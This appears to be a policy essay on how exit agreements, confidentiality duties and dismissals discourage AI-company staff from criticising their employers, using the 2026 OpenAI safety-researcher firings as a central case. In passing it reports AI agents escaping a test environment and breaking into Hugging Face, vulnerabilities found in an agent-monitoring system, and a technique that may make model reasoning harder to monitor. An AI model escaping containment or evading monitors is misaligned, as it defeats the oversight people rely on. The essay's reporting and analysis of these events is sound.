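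A number, δ (delta), measures the protection. Adding or removing one report may change the probability of any pattern of audits by at most δ. Watching the audits can therefore raise a company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed a particular report by at most δ/2. If δ is 0.1 and the company starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, the audits can raise that to at most 55%.

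One simple method is to audit a random company some of the time and the most-reported company the rest of the time. Richter and Kusner prove that this is hardly better than always choosing at random. With ten companies, a purely random choice picks the most-reported one 10% of the time. With δ at 0.1, the simple method picks it at most 20% of the time.

Their alternative keeps a running count of reports about each company, adds random noise to the counts and audits the company with the highest noisy total. The noise grows very slowly with the number of audits. If one company collects many more reports than the others, its lead soon outweighs the noise and the auditor usually picks it. In simulations, this worked substantially better than the simple method.

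The protection also limits the effect of each report, which is a serious drawback for people like Ana. With δ at 0.1, one report from her can raise the chance of an audit at her company by at most ten percentage points, because a larger effect would give her away. The method suits a problem that dozens of employees report, but a rare danger that only one tester has noticed could go unaudited for a long time. If Ana reports five times to get attention, the limit on the company's advantage rises from 5 percentage points to 25, so its 50% guess could become 75%.

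The regulator also has to accept that it will sometimes inspect the wrong company, and Ana has to trust it with her report. The guarantee covers only the choice of which company to audit. Random selection will not protect her if the inspectors arrive and immediately ask for the results of one particular biological weapons test, so they would need to ask for a broad set of records at every audit.

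## How strongly do such terms deter criticism?

Whistleblower laws don't protect most public criticism, so an employee whose contract forbids it must decide whether speaking is worth the risk. Nobody has measured how many AI workers have stayed silent for this reason. Simple arithmetic shows why a threat can deter people even if the company will probably never act on it, and studies from other industries give some idea of whether people respond as the arithmetic predicts.

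### The cost of a small risk

Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested equity and $300,000 in savings, and thinks criticising the company would carry a 20% chance of losing the equity. Their expected loss from speaking is $400,000.

For most people the true cost is higher than that average, because losing nearly everything hurts more than the dollar amount suggests. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that halving someone's wealth hurts them equally whether they start with $2.3 million or $300,000. In millions of dollars, the calculation runs as follows:

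1. An employee who stays silent has 2.3.
2. An employee who speaks has an 80% chance of keeping 2.3 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0.3. Their expected utility is 0.8 × ln 2.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.3, or about 0.426.
3. A certain fortune of 2.3 × (0.3/2.3)^0.2, or about 1.53, gives the same utility.
4. The risk is therefore as bad as a certain loss of 2.3 − 1.53 = 0.77, or $770,000.

On this model, the employee should speak only if doing so is worth more than $770,000 to them, a third of everything they own.

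| Chance of losing the equity | Average loss | Equivalent certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $46,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $223,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $424,000 |
| 20% | $400,000 | $770,000 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,469,000 |
| 100% | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Even a 1% chance of losing the equity is equivalent to a $46,000 loss for this person, which is probably enough to deter someone with a moderate complaint. OpenAI's warning that refusing to sign "could impact" an employee's equity could therefore have worked even if employees doubted the company would act on it.

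The same threat deters richer people less. For someone with $3 million in savings and the same $2 million in equity, a 20% risk of losing the equity would be as bad as a certain loss of about $486,000. Staff who have already sold a lot of shares can therefore speak out more easily than those whose wealth is still in unsold shares.

The model leaves out legal fees, which make speaking more expensive, and conscience, which can outweigh any sum in the table. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. The model also assumes that people can estimate the risk, but an employee who has never heard of anyone defying the company has almost nothing to base an estimate on.

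### Why an unused threat can still work

A company has to carry out a threat only when somebody defies it, so OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled vested units cannot show that the threat was harmless. If a hundred former employees wanted to criticise their old company but all decided that the risk was too high, the company would cancel nobody's equity, just as it would if none of them had anything to say. The statement does matter to the former employees, who kept their money.

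People sometimes silence themselves without hearing from the company. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), a working paper by the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, retells the case of Pariss Athena, who described on a podcast the racism she had experienced at a large technology company. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down. She had forgotten signing an NDA as an intern there, and she feared legal action. A law review note, *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), likewise argues that confidentiality agreements do harm even when employers don't enforce them.

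An empty threat should eventually lose its force as people defy it and others see that nothing happens, but secrecy slows this down. OpenAI's release required signers to keep its terms confidential, and Neel Nanda's agreement with Anthropic required him to keep even its existence confidential. People who signed unhappily could not publicly explain what they had signed, so current staff saw colleagues leave without complaint and could easily conclude that nobody minded the terms.

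Secrecy also keeps objectors from finding each other. If thirty former employees spoke out on the same day, the company would have to cancel the equity of all thirty or back down, and the uproar would make cancellation much less attractive. Each of them might then put the risk at 5% instead of 20%, which would cut the cost in the table from $770,000 to $223,000. But it is hard to organise thirty people who are forbidden to discuss the terms they share. Once Vox published OpenAI's terms, anger among the staff helped to end them within days. Google DeepMind's British employees started comparing contracts only after Sofia Liguori mentioned hers in an interview.

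Departing staff can still talk privately, and rumours spread quickly in a small industry. Secrecy therefore probably delays collective objections more than it prevents them, but OpenAI's terms had been in place for years before they became public.

### What happened when states limited NDAs

The best evidence that such contracts reduce criticism comes from outside AI. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) examines anonymous reviews of employers that workers posted on the website Glassdoor. Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois in 2019 or 2020 stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. The paper's definition of "NDA" includes promises not to disparage.

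In the working paper, Sockin and colleagues compared how reviews changed after each law in industries where NDAs were common and in industries where they were rare, then checked the result against states without such laws. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the states that passed these laws also passed other laws against harassment, which may have improved workplaces. The NDA rates came from a survey of 33,000 workers and ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. The main analysis covered about 3.65 million reviews from 2015 to 2021.

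After the laws took effect, the average rating fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). The part of reviews listing an employer's drawbacks grew by about 8%, while the part listing its advantages stayed the same length, which is hard to explain by people simply writing more. Ratings fell mainly at companies that already had poor ones, which suggests that the agreements had been hiding real problems.

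These effects are clear but not enormous. In the working paper, which has slightly smaller estimates, ratings fell by about 0.16 stars on a five-star scale. The share of reviews that mentioned harassment rose from 1.9% to roughly 2.3%. Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, presumably because they were less afraid of retaliation.

Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effect on ratings and on hidden identities to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein had caused a similar but temporary fall in ratings more than a year earlier. Workers may have criticised their employers more freely once they learned that others objected to these contracts, which fits the argument about secrecy. But the news may also have made them think more about harassment.

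Such terms very probably deter criticism at AI companies too, but the size of the effect does not carry over. A Glassdoor reviewer is anonymous and usually risks a lawyer's letter. Employers have filed more than 100 lawsuits to unmask reviewers, and most have failed. Under the 2024 terms, a safety researcher who criticised OpenAI in their own name could have lost millions of dollars. That points to a stronger deterrent, although AI researchers can find new jobs and pay lawyers more easily than most workers.

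The laws also freed people to speak about unlawful conduct only. Nobody has studied the effect of a law that frees workers to criticise dangerous but legal conduct.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that press coverage of companies also increased and became more negative after states weakened NDAs about misconduct, compared with companies elsewhere. The extra articles dealt mostly with legal issues and social responsibility. Share prices reacted more strongly to these articles, so investors apparently learned something new from them. This evidence is closer to the situation of an AI employee who wants to talk to a journalist. But the increase came mainly at companies with large workforces and high media visibility, and OpenAI has the visibility but not the large workforce.

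*Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, a study of more than 50,000 venture-backed American startups, links reforms that let workers speak more freely about harassment to a fall of about 8% in the hiring of women, concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated firms. A plausible reason is that some founders avoided hiring the people most likely to have something to report. If lawmakers voided contractual bans on criticism over AI risk, companies might similarly become warier of hiring outspoken safety researchers. That possibility would justify monitoring their hiring, but it would be a weak reason to keep the bans.

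### Stock options and whistleblowing

Equity may discourage whistleblowing even without a contract that threatens to take it away. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied stock options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price and so gain value when the share price rises. An employee who exposes their company's overstated profits will probably reduce the value of their own options.

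Posner (2016) summarises data on 784 shareholder lawsuits over alleged misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. During the alleged misreporting, these companies granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. Among the accused companies, those without a whistleblower granted 2.44%, and those with one granted 1.37%.

This fits the theory that companies were paying for silence, but it does not prove it. A company may also pay its staff in options instead of wages because it is short of cash or because its shares are overpriced. The economists called their own evidence "circumstantial", and a published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls it "puzzling in several respects". The sample also contains only companies that were sued, so it misses any fraud that silence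 hid completely.

Equity could plausibly have the opposite effect. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud early, so people who own stock might be more willing to report one. An AI employee who expects an unsafe product to ruin the company could reason the same way.

The study applies only partly to AI companies. Options deter whistleblowers because exposing fraud can lower the share price, and a researcher's complaint about safety is much less likely to do that. If the complaint lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, someone with $2 million in equity would lose $20,000. Under an equity threat, the critic could lose the whole $2 million even if the criticism had no effect on the company's value. The threat in OpenAI's exit papers was therefore probably a stronger deterrent than the options in the study, but the study didn't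 measure the effect of such threats.

Whistleblowers in the sample also had little prospect of a reward to offset the stock options they stood to lose. Posner notes that the securities regulator's main reward programme took effect only in August 2011.

### Thirty people who reported wrongdoing

Individual cases show more clearly what people feared. Beri and Baker, who proposed an AI whistleblower office, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. The researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each and recorded a motive or fear only where they had good evidence for it. They therefore report ranges, from the clear cases alone to the clear and unclear cases combined.

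| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Were deterred at first by fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Were deterred at first by social pressure | 47–77% |
| Were deterred at first by doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |

Among the notable whistleblowers on Beri and Baker's list, fear of legal consequences was clearly present in only five cases and clearly absent in twelve, with the rest uncertain. This is some evidence that contracts deter people less than concerns about colleagues and careers do. But the list includes only people who spoke up, so it leaves out anyone whom a contract completely silenced. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by looking at colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing and kept quiet, but they found too little information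 to publish.

The same problem affects the figures on fear. At least 43% of these whistleblowers feared retaliation and reported anyway, and fear could well be more common among people who stayed silent. Older research cited by Richter and Kusner links a stronger perceived threat of retaliation to a weaker intention to report, but intentions only roughly predict behavior.

At least 77% of the 30 whistleblowers reported while they still worked for the organisation. Exit terms like OpenAI's mainly restrain people who have left, so they would not have restrained most of these whistleblowers. Such terms may matter more in AI, where many of the best-known critics spoke after resigning. The sample also includes government employees, and a fifth of the cases come from intelligence work, where the legal risks are very different from those at a technology company.

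### Surveys of AI staff

There is little direct evidence from AI workers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which 82% kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputation. However, "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of a few leading laboratories. Non-disparagement agreements also have little to do with what people say to colleagues in meetings, so the study is better evidence of ordinary workplace caution than of the effect of contracts.

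In an interview quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, one insider expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Removing equity threats would not remove this fear, because such threats are overt and direct.

AIWI has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It includes questions about barriers to speaking up, and AIWI plans to publish a report. AIWI does not intend to compare companies, so the survey will not show whether people who signed a ban on criticism are more reluctant to speak than people who never did. Respondents may also differ from their colleagues, because the most frightened employees could avoid even an anonymous survey, while those with a grievance have more reason to complete it.

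Employers can make such research harder. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at the company's employees. The company's name is not public.

### The people who spoke anyway

Some people were not deterred. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's papers, and at least one other former employee turned down the first version and hired a lawyer. Thirteen people signed the "right to warn" letter. Liguori criticised Google while her contract still contained a lifetime ban on doing so, and Sarah Wynn-Williams published a book despite her own ban.

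Public departures and complaints were frequent in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned in September. In October, David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, criticised the company's culture in an essay and called for safety standards like those of the nuclear industry (630 KHOW, *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*, 2026). That month, three dismissed researchers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

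These cases show that the terms did not silence everyone, but they are weaker evidence that the terms had little effect. The letter came out twelve days after OpenAI had released former staff from their promises, and six of the thirteen signatories still withheld their names. OpenAI's critics in 2026 spoke more than two years after it had dropped its standard ban on disparagement. If anything, had the threat worked, one would expect a burst of criticism once it was gone. Jan Leike's case is better evidence that the terms had little effect, since he accused OpenAI of neglecting safety six days before it wrote to release former staff, but it is not known whether he had signed such an agreement.

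Some critics also had less to lose than a typical long-serving employee. Coxon had no vested equity, and no report links Liguori's contract to equity. Their willingness to speak is weak evidence that a colleague with $2 million at stake would do the same.

Many insiders now speak anonymously. AIWI has collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders took concerns to journalists without giving their names, compared with six named whistleblowers whose cases unfolded over many years. The anonymous insiders may have feared dismissal or lawsuits over leaked documents as much as any ban on criticism. The 16 cases are also a selection of those that reached the press, so they can't show how common such concerns are.

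### How to count the people who stayed silent

The number of former employees who criticise a company in public does not show how many others a ban on criticism has deterred. Suppose 500 people have left a company under such a ban, and ten of them criticise it publicly. The ban silenced two people if twelve wanted to speak, and 190 if 200 did, but an outsider sees ten critics in either case. More critics the following year could mean that the ban has weakened, the company has behaved worse, or more people have left.

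AIWI repeats a claim from the forum LessWrong that OpenAI's terms bound more than 500 former employees and that only five have publicly confirmed their release. Most of the others probably received OpenAI's memo releasing them and saw no reason to announce it, so their silence doesn't show that they are still afraid.

OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to release former staff from their non-disparagement terms offers one way to estimate the effect. Researchers could count public criticism by people who had already left OpenAI, in the year before the release and the year after, and compare it with criticism by former staff of a company whose terms did not change. But the release came in the middle of a scandal, which gave people new things to criticise and journalists new reasons to call them. Sockin and colleagues had similar trouble separating the effects of the laws they studied from the effects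 of news coverage about those laws.

Google DeepMind may provide a cleaner test. It recently stopped extending the ban past employment in new British contracts but left existing ones unchanged. People hired shortly before and after the change should be similar in most other ways, so a difference in how often they criticise Google after leaving would probably come from the contract. The comparison would take years, and Google's assurance that it does not apply the ban to former staff may shrink the difference.

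A survey could ask former employees directly whether they have held back criticism because of an agreement, and still protect them. It could use randomised response, a technique that Richter and Kusner discuss as a way to choose audits. For example, 200 former employees could each privately flip a coin, answer "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answer honestly on tails. The coin alone should produce about 100 yeses. If 120 people say yes, roughly 20 of the 100 honest answers were yes, which suggests that 20% held back. Nobody could tell whether a particular person said yes because of the coin or because they had held back. With only 200 people, though, the estimate is imprecise, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 34%.

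*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules, partly by interviewing current staff. It cites evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, but warns that employees may censor themselves. Reviewers would probably hear more if the company first confirmed in writing that no agreement restricts what staff can tell them.

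The companies already have some of the most useful data. OpenAI, for example, could publish how many departing employees it asked to sign, how many refused, how many asked for more time and how many signed after a warning about their equity. A high signing rate would not by itself show how much criticism the agreements prevented, since many people leave with nothing critical to say. But if people who first asked for more time nearly always signed after the warning, that would be fairly strong evidence that the warning changed their decision.

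## What still discourages criticism once the clauses are gone?

Someone who resigns from OpenAI today can call the company reckless in a newspaper without violating its standard exit documents. Staff still have other reasons to keep quiet. They owe the company confidentiality, and if it dismisses them, they lose any unvested equity. The company also controls most sales of its shares, and the industry is small enough that other employers soon hear what it thinks of someone.

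The best recent example is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they acted within the company's norms, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety first.

### Confidentiality and dismissal

A confidentiality duty is harder to understand than a ban on criticism, because employees have to judge each fact they pass on. Suppose an engineer wants an outside expert's opinion on a safety test, and deletes the model's name and all the scores from a memo before sending it. The company may later decide that the testing method was secret too. The engineer can't be sure in advance, and a wrong guess may mean dismissal, so a cautious person will hold back even things they could safely have shared.

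Companies can justify confidentiality much more easily than a ban on criticism, because the design of a leading model may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. OpenAI dropped its ban in a memo, but no AI company could give up confidentiality, so it will keep discouraging criticism whatever happens to exit agreements.

Fear of dismissal still discourages criticism from employees who want to stay, whereas OpenAI's old exit terms restrained people who had left. California employers can usually dismiss someone without notice or explanation, as long as the real reason is lawful. A dismissed employee has less to lose by speaking. Wang, Korbak and Balesni published a critical letter about a week after losing their jobs, but their former colleagues still had jobs to protect. A dismissal could therefore add to the number of outspoken former employees while making everyone still at the company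 more afraid to speak.

### Unvested equity and share sales

An employee can lose more money by being dismissed than the old exit terms put at risk. Suppose a researcher receives a $6 million equity grant that vests evenly over four years, and the share price stays flat. After one year, $1.5 million has vested. Under the 2024 terms, a researcher who resigned then and refused to sign would have risked losing that $1.5 million. A researcher dismissed at that point keeps it but loses the chance to earn the other $4.5 million.

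A rival company can replace much of this unvested equity with a new grant. Someone who expects such an offer has much less reason to fear dismissal than these figures suggest, unless the dismissal itself would deter rivals from hiring them.

The end of OpenAI's vesting cliff helps new staff a little. If the grant in this example vests monthly, a researcher dismissed after eleven months would keep about $1.4 million instead of nothing.

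OpenAI's control over share sales can also affect people it has dismissed. If the rule that sellers must comply with company policies still applies after the switch to ordinary stock, OpenAI could cite mishandled information as a reason to exclude someone from a tender offer. It is not known to have done so, but a former employee with most of their wealth in unsold shares has good reason to avoid a quarrel with the company until it goes public.

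### Reputation in a small industry

Safety researchers move among a fairly small number of companies, nonprofits and government bodies, where many people know each other. Before joining OpenAI's safety staff, for example, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Balesni helped start the testing group Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. An employer with secrets to protect may hesitate to hire someone whose last company publicly accused them of a breach of trust, even if the accusation is unfair.

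A bad reputation can harm people who own no equity and have signed nothing. If OpenAI publicly accuses a former employee, releasing that person from a clause won't make other employers forget the accusation. A mutual non-disparagement agreement might have stopped the company from making the accusation publicly, which is one reason a departing employee might want one.

The damage to a critic's career need not last. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, now leads the AI Futures Project, a well-known forecasting group. But nonprofit jobs rarely come with millions of dollars in shares, so a researcher who can work only at nonprofits after speaking out still loses a lot of money.

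The groups that test AI models may also have to be careful about criticizing AI companies. METR and Apollo Research need a company's permission to examine its unreleased systems, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### OpenAI's account of the October dismissals

Much of the dispute goes back to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News.

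When the dismissals became public, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026).

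OpenAI denied retaliating against the three dismissed employees. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

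OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. On 1 September, The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind the company's Astra model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position might well enforce its rules more strictly than it had a few months earlier, without wanting to punish anyone for their views on safety.

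### The researchers' account

The three answered on 8 October in a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee or advise on OpenAI's work. They denied leaking the story about Astra, which had reported that the new technique might make models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues argued that they had no motive, because the article had damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to limit such techniques. The argument is sensible but proves little by itself.

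Korbak wrote on X that he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the company told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, nobody had handled an investigation like this before, the company was writing its policies as the work went on, and he did his best to follow them.

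Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models monitorable. People can now check for dangerous plans partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this may stop working if companies build models that reason in a form people can't read. Persuading several companies to avoid that requires a lot of contact with outsiders. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated the work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

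Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access so she could help with recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to do so. Because her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

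Her story should be possible to check, because OpenAI presumably still has her requests to IT and the record of when she opened the message. If those records support her, a mistake she reported within minutes seems a very weak reason to dismiss anyone. OpenAI says it found more than the researchers have disclosed, but has not said what else it found in her case.

The three also complained that staff no longer knew what was allowed. Some former colleagues might reasonably reply that the rules on secrets were always clear. But even people who trust the company's account don't know exactly what the three did, so they can't easily tell which of their own conversations are safe.

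### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information that the researchers allegedly mishandled. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. That could mean a valuable secret or a general description that an evaluator needed to understand a log file.

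The Wall Street Journal reported more details on 22 October. According to EconoTimes' summary of that report, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved for this purpose, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

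Disappearing messages are weak evidence of wrongdoing, because many people who care about security use them routinely. But they make it harder for OpenAI to establish what the researchers shared and for the researchers to prove that they shared nothing confidential. The phone checks may discourage contact with outside experts, since other employees now know that the company may ask to see their private messages.

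It is unknown whether OpenAI offered the three any severance, or asked them to sign a release or a promise not to criticise it. They did not mention equity or severance in their letter. They criticised the company publicly soon afterwards, which suggests they had not signed a broad ban on criticism.

They probably lost a good deal of unvested equity. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, so she had been back for less than two years. If she received a single grant on an ordinary four-year schedule when she returned, more than half of it had not vested. Her terms and those of her colleagues are not public. There is no report that OpenAI threatened anyone's vested equity.

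On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three dismissed whistleblowers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

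Casar's letter also describes two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, employees who fear no punishment could still conclude that a warning would achieve nothing. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, and no reply appears to be public.

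The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It did not, and METR is one of the four groups in the pilot the company announced on 16 November.

### Should employees be free to talk to outside evaluators?

Casar described the three researchers as apparent whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, said in comments that Nolan quotes that he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought such disclosures "probably shouldn't" have legal protection, but added that this did not make the dismissals right.

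Bullock did not explain why the law should leave such disclosures unprotected, but there are good reasons. A regulator has legal duties and answers to the public, whereas anyone can found a private group and call it a safety organisation. If a company's secrets reach that group without an agreement, the company may have no good way to control how they are used or shared. A broad right to share information with such groups could also be useful to an employee who was really helping a competitor.

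Korbak and colleagues argue that people inside and outside the companies need to work together in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways". An evaluator may need to ask whether a strange result is a software bug, which logs exist or why a monitor failed, and each answer leads to another question. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood only six days inside the company, so they would have learned very little if every reply had waited a day for a lawyer's approval.

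In a separate project with closer access, METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents, and METR reported several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR had not checked this.

OpenAI had authorised that project, so it is evidence for approved access rather than for a right to share information without permission. Bullock's position and the researchers' are therefore less at odds than they first appear, because he was discussing what the law should protect, while they asked OpenAI to clarify how its employees may work with outside groups. Written rules could name the evaluators, the approved apps, the kinds of information staff may share and someone who can answer a question within the hour. They could also guarantee that an honest mistake, if promptly reported, will not lead to dismissal.

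Such rules would not help if a company limited an evaluator's access in order to hide a danger. An employee who discovered this would need to report it to a regulator with enough expertise to act, because the company could lawfully forbid them to tell the evaluator.

### Earlier dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, described a dispute much like Balesni's. He said the document he was accused of leaking was a brainstorm about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing sensitive details. He said this was normal practice at OpenAI at the time. He also blamed his dismissal on a memo to the board about poor security. OpenAI said it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure.

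Aschenbrenner's case makes it harder to believe that OpenAI suddenly changed its rules in autumn 2026, because more than two years earlier the company had dismissed him over information shared with outside researchers. It may have enforced the same rule both times. But if Aschenbrenner and the three researchers are right that such sharing was common, OpenAI may also have ignored it until the person doing it became inconvenient.

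In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had also raised concerns about child safety and lost her job within weeks. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", KFGO reported. The public evidence doesn't show which account is correct.

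A former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026. He says it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. xAI does not appear to have responded publicly. These are only his allegations, but the lawsuit could force xAI to produce documents and explain its decision.

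### How to tell retaliation from ordinary enforcement

A company can dismiss a critic for a real breach of its rules or use a minor breach as a pretext. It may also do both at once, by investigating the critic more thoroughly than other employees and finding a breach. Four kinds of evidence would help distinguish these cases.

**Timing** is the easiest evidence to find and often the least conclusive. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers about a month after both METR's report and The Information's article on Astra. The dismissals might reflect anger over METR's investigation, but they could also have followed a search for the source of a leak, which could easily take a month. It would be more useful to know when OpenAI began investigating each researcher, and whether it already had evidence of a breach by then.

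Comparing similar cases would reveal more. Suppose a company finds that 40 employees used an unapproved app to discuss work with outsiders. Four of them are known critics, and the company dismisses only three people, all of them critics. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance of picking only critics would have been about 1 in 2,500. The critics may have shared more serious secrets, so an investigator would also have to compare what each person sent. OpenAI could publish such numbers without naming anyone.

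The letter mentions a petition called Pacing the Frontier, signed by 394 OpenAI employees, about a tenth of the staff. There is no report that the company dismissed anyone for signing, which gives some support to its statement that it tolerates open disagreement. But signing a petition is much safer than helping an outside organisation investigate an embarrassing incident, and OpenAI might treat the two differently.

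Written reasons for a dismissal make it harder for a company to change its explanation later. Korbak says he received the reasons for his dismissal only verbally. OpenAI may have private details to protect, but it could give each dismissed employee a confidential letter that names the rule, the date and the act. An employee who had done something serious would then find it harder to present the dismissal as unexplained.

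An independent review would probably settle the most. A lawyer accepted by both sides could read the messages, policies and IT records in confidence, and publish only whether the conduct broke a rule that OpenAI enforced against other people. The Safety and Security Committee could order the review, but it is part of OpenAI's board, so the researchers would have reason to want a say in choosing the lawyer. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the review would pose little risk to it. No such review appears to have taken place.

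## Is this how backsliding governments silence critics?

OpenAI's exit terms worked much like the methods that some elected leaders use against their critics. Those leaders usually use ordinary laws to make criticism ruinously expensive instead of banning it outright, and most people then keep quiet. But OpenAI had much less power than a government. It could not imprison anyone, and it gave way within six days of the first news report.

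### How elected leaders weaken their critics

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of institutions that sustain a democracy. Since the Cold War, coups and blatant election-day fraud have become rarer, while a slower process Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement has become more common. An elected leader weakens the courts, the press and other checks one by one, through votes or lawful decrees, and can present each change as the will of the voters. According to *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021), small steps also divide and disorient the opposition, presumably because no single step seems worth a fight.

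Varol (2015) explains in *Stealth Authoritarianism* why such leaders prefer legal methods. Banning a book or jailing an editor attracts protest and can make the forbidden work more popular. After the Turkish government seized an unpublished book about Islamists in the police, the text appeared online and was downloaded more than 100,000 times in a day. A libel suit or a tax audit causes less outrage, and because democracies use both, observers struggle to tell abuse from ordinary enforcement.

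Economic pressure is even easier to deny. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes countries where the government's opponents lose their jobs, and critical newspapers lose their advertising until a businessman friendly to the government buys them. The victims can rarely win in court, because few constitutions guarantee jobs or advertising. These governments also leave a few critics alone, which helps them pass for democracies.

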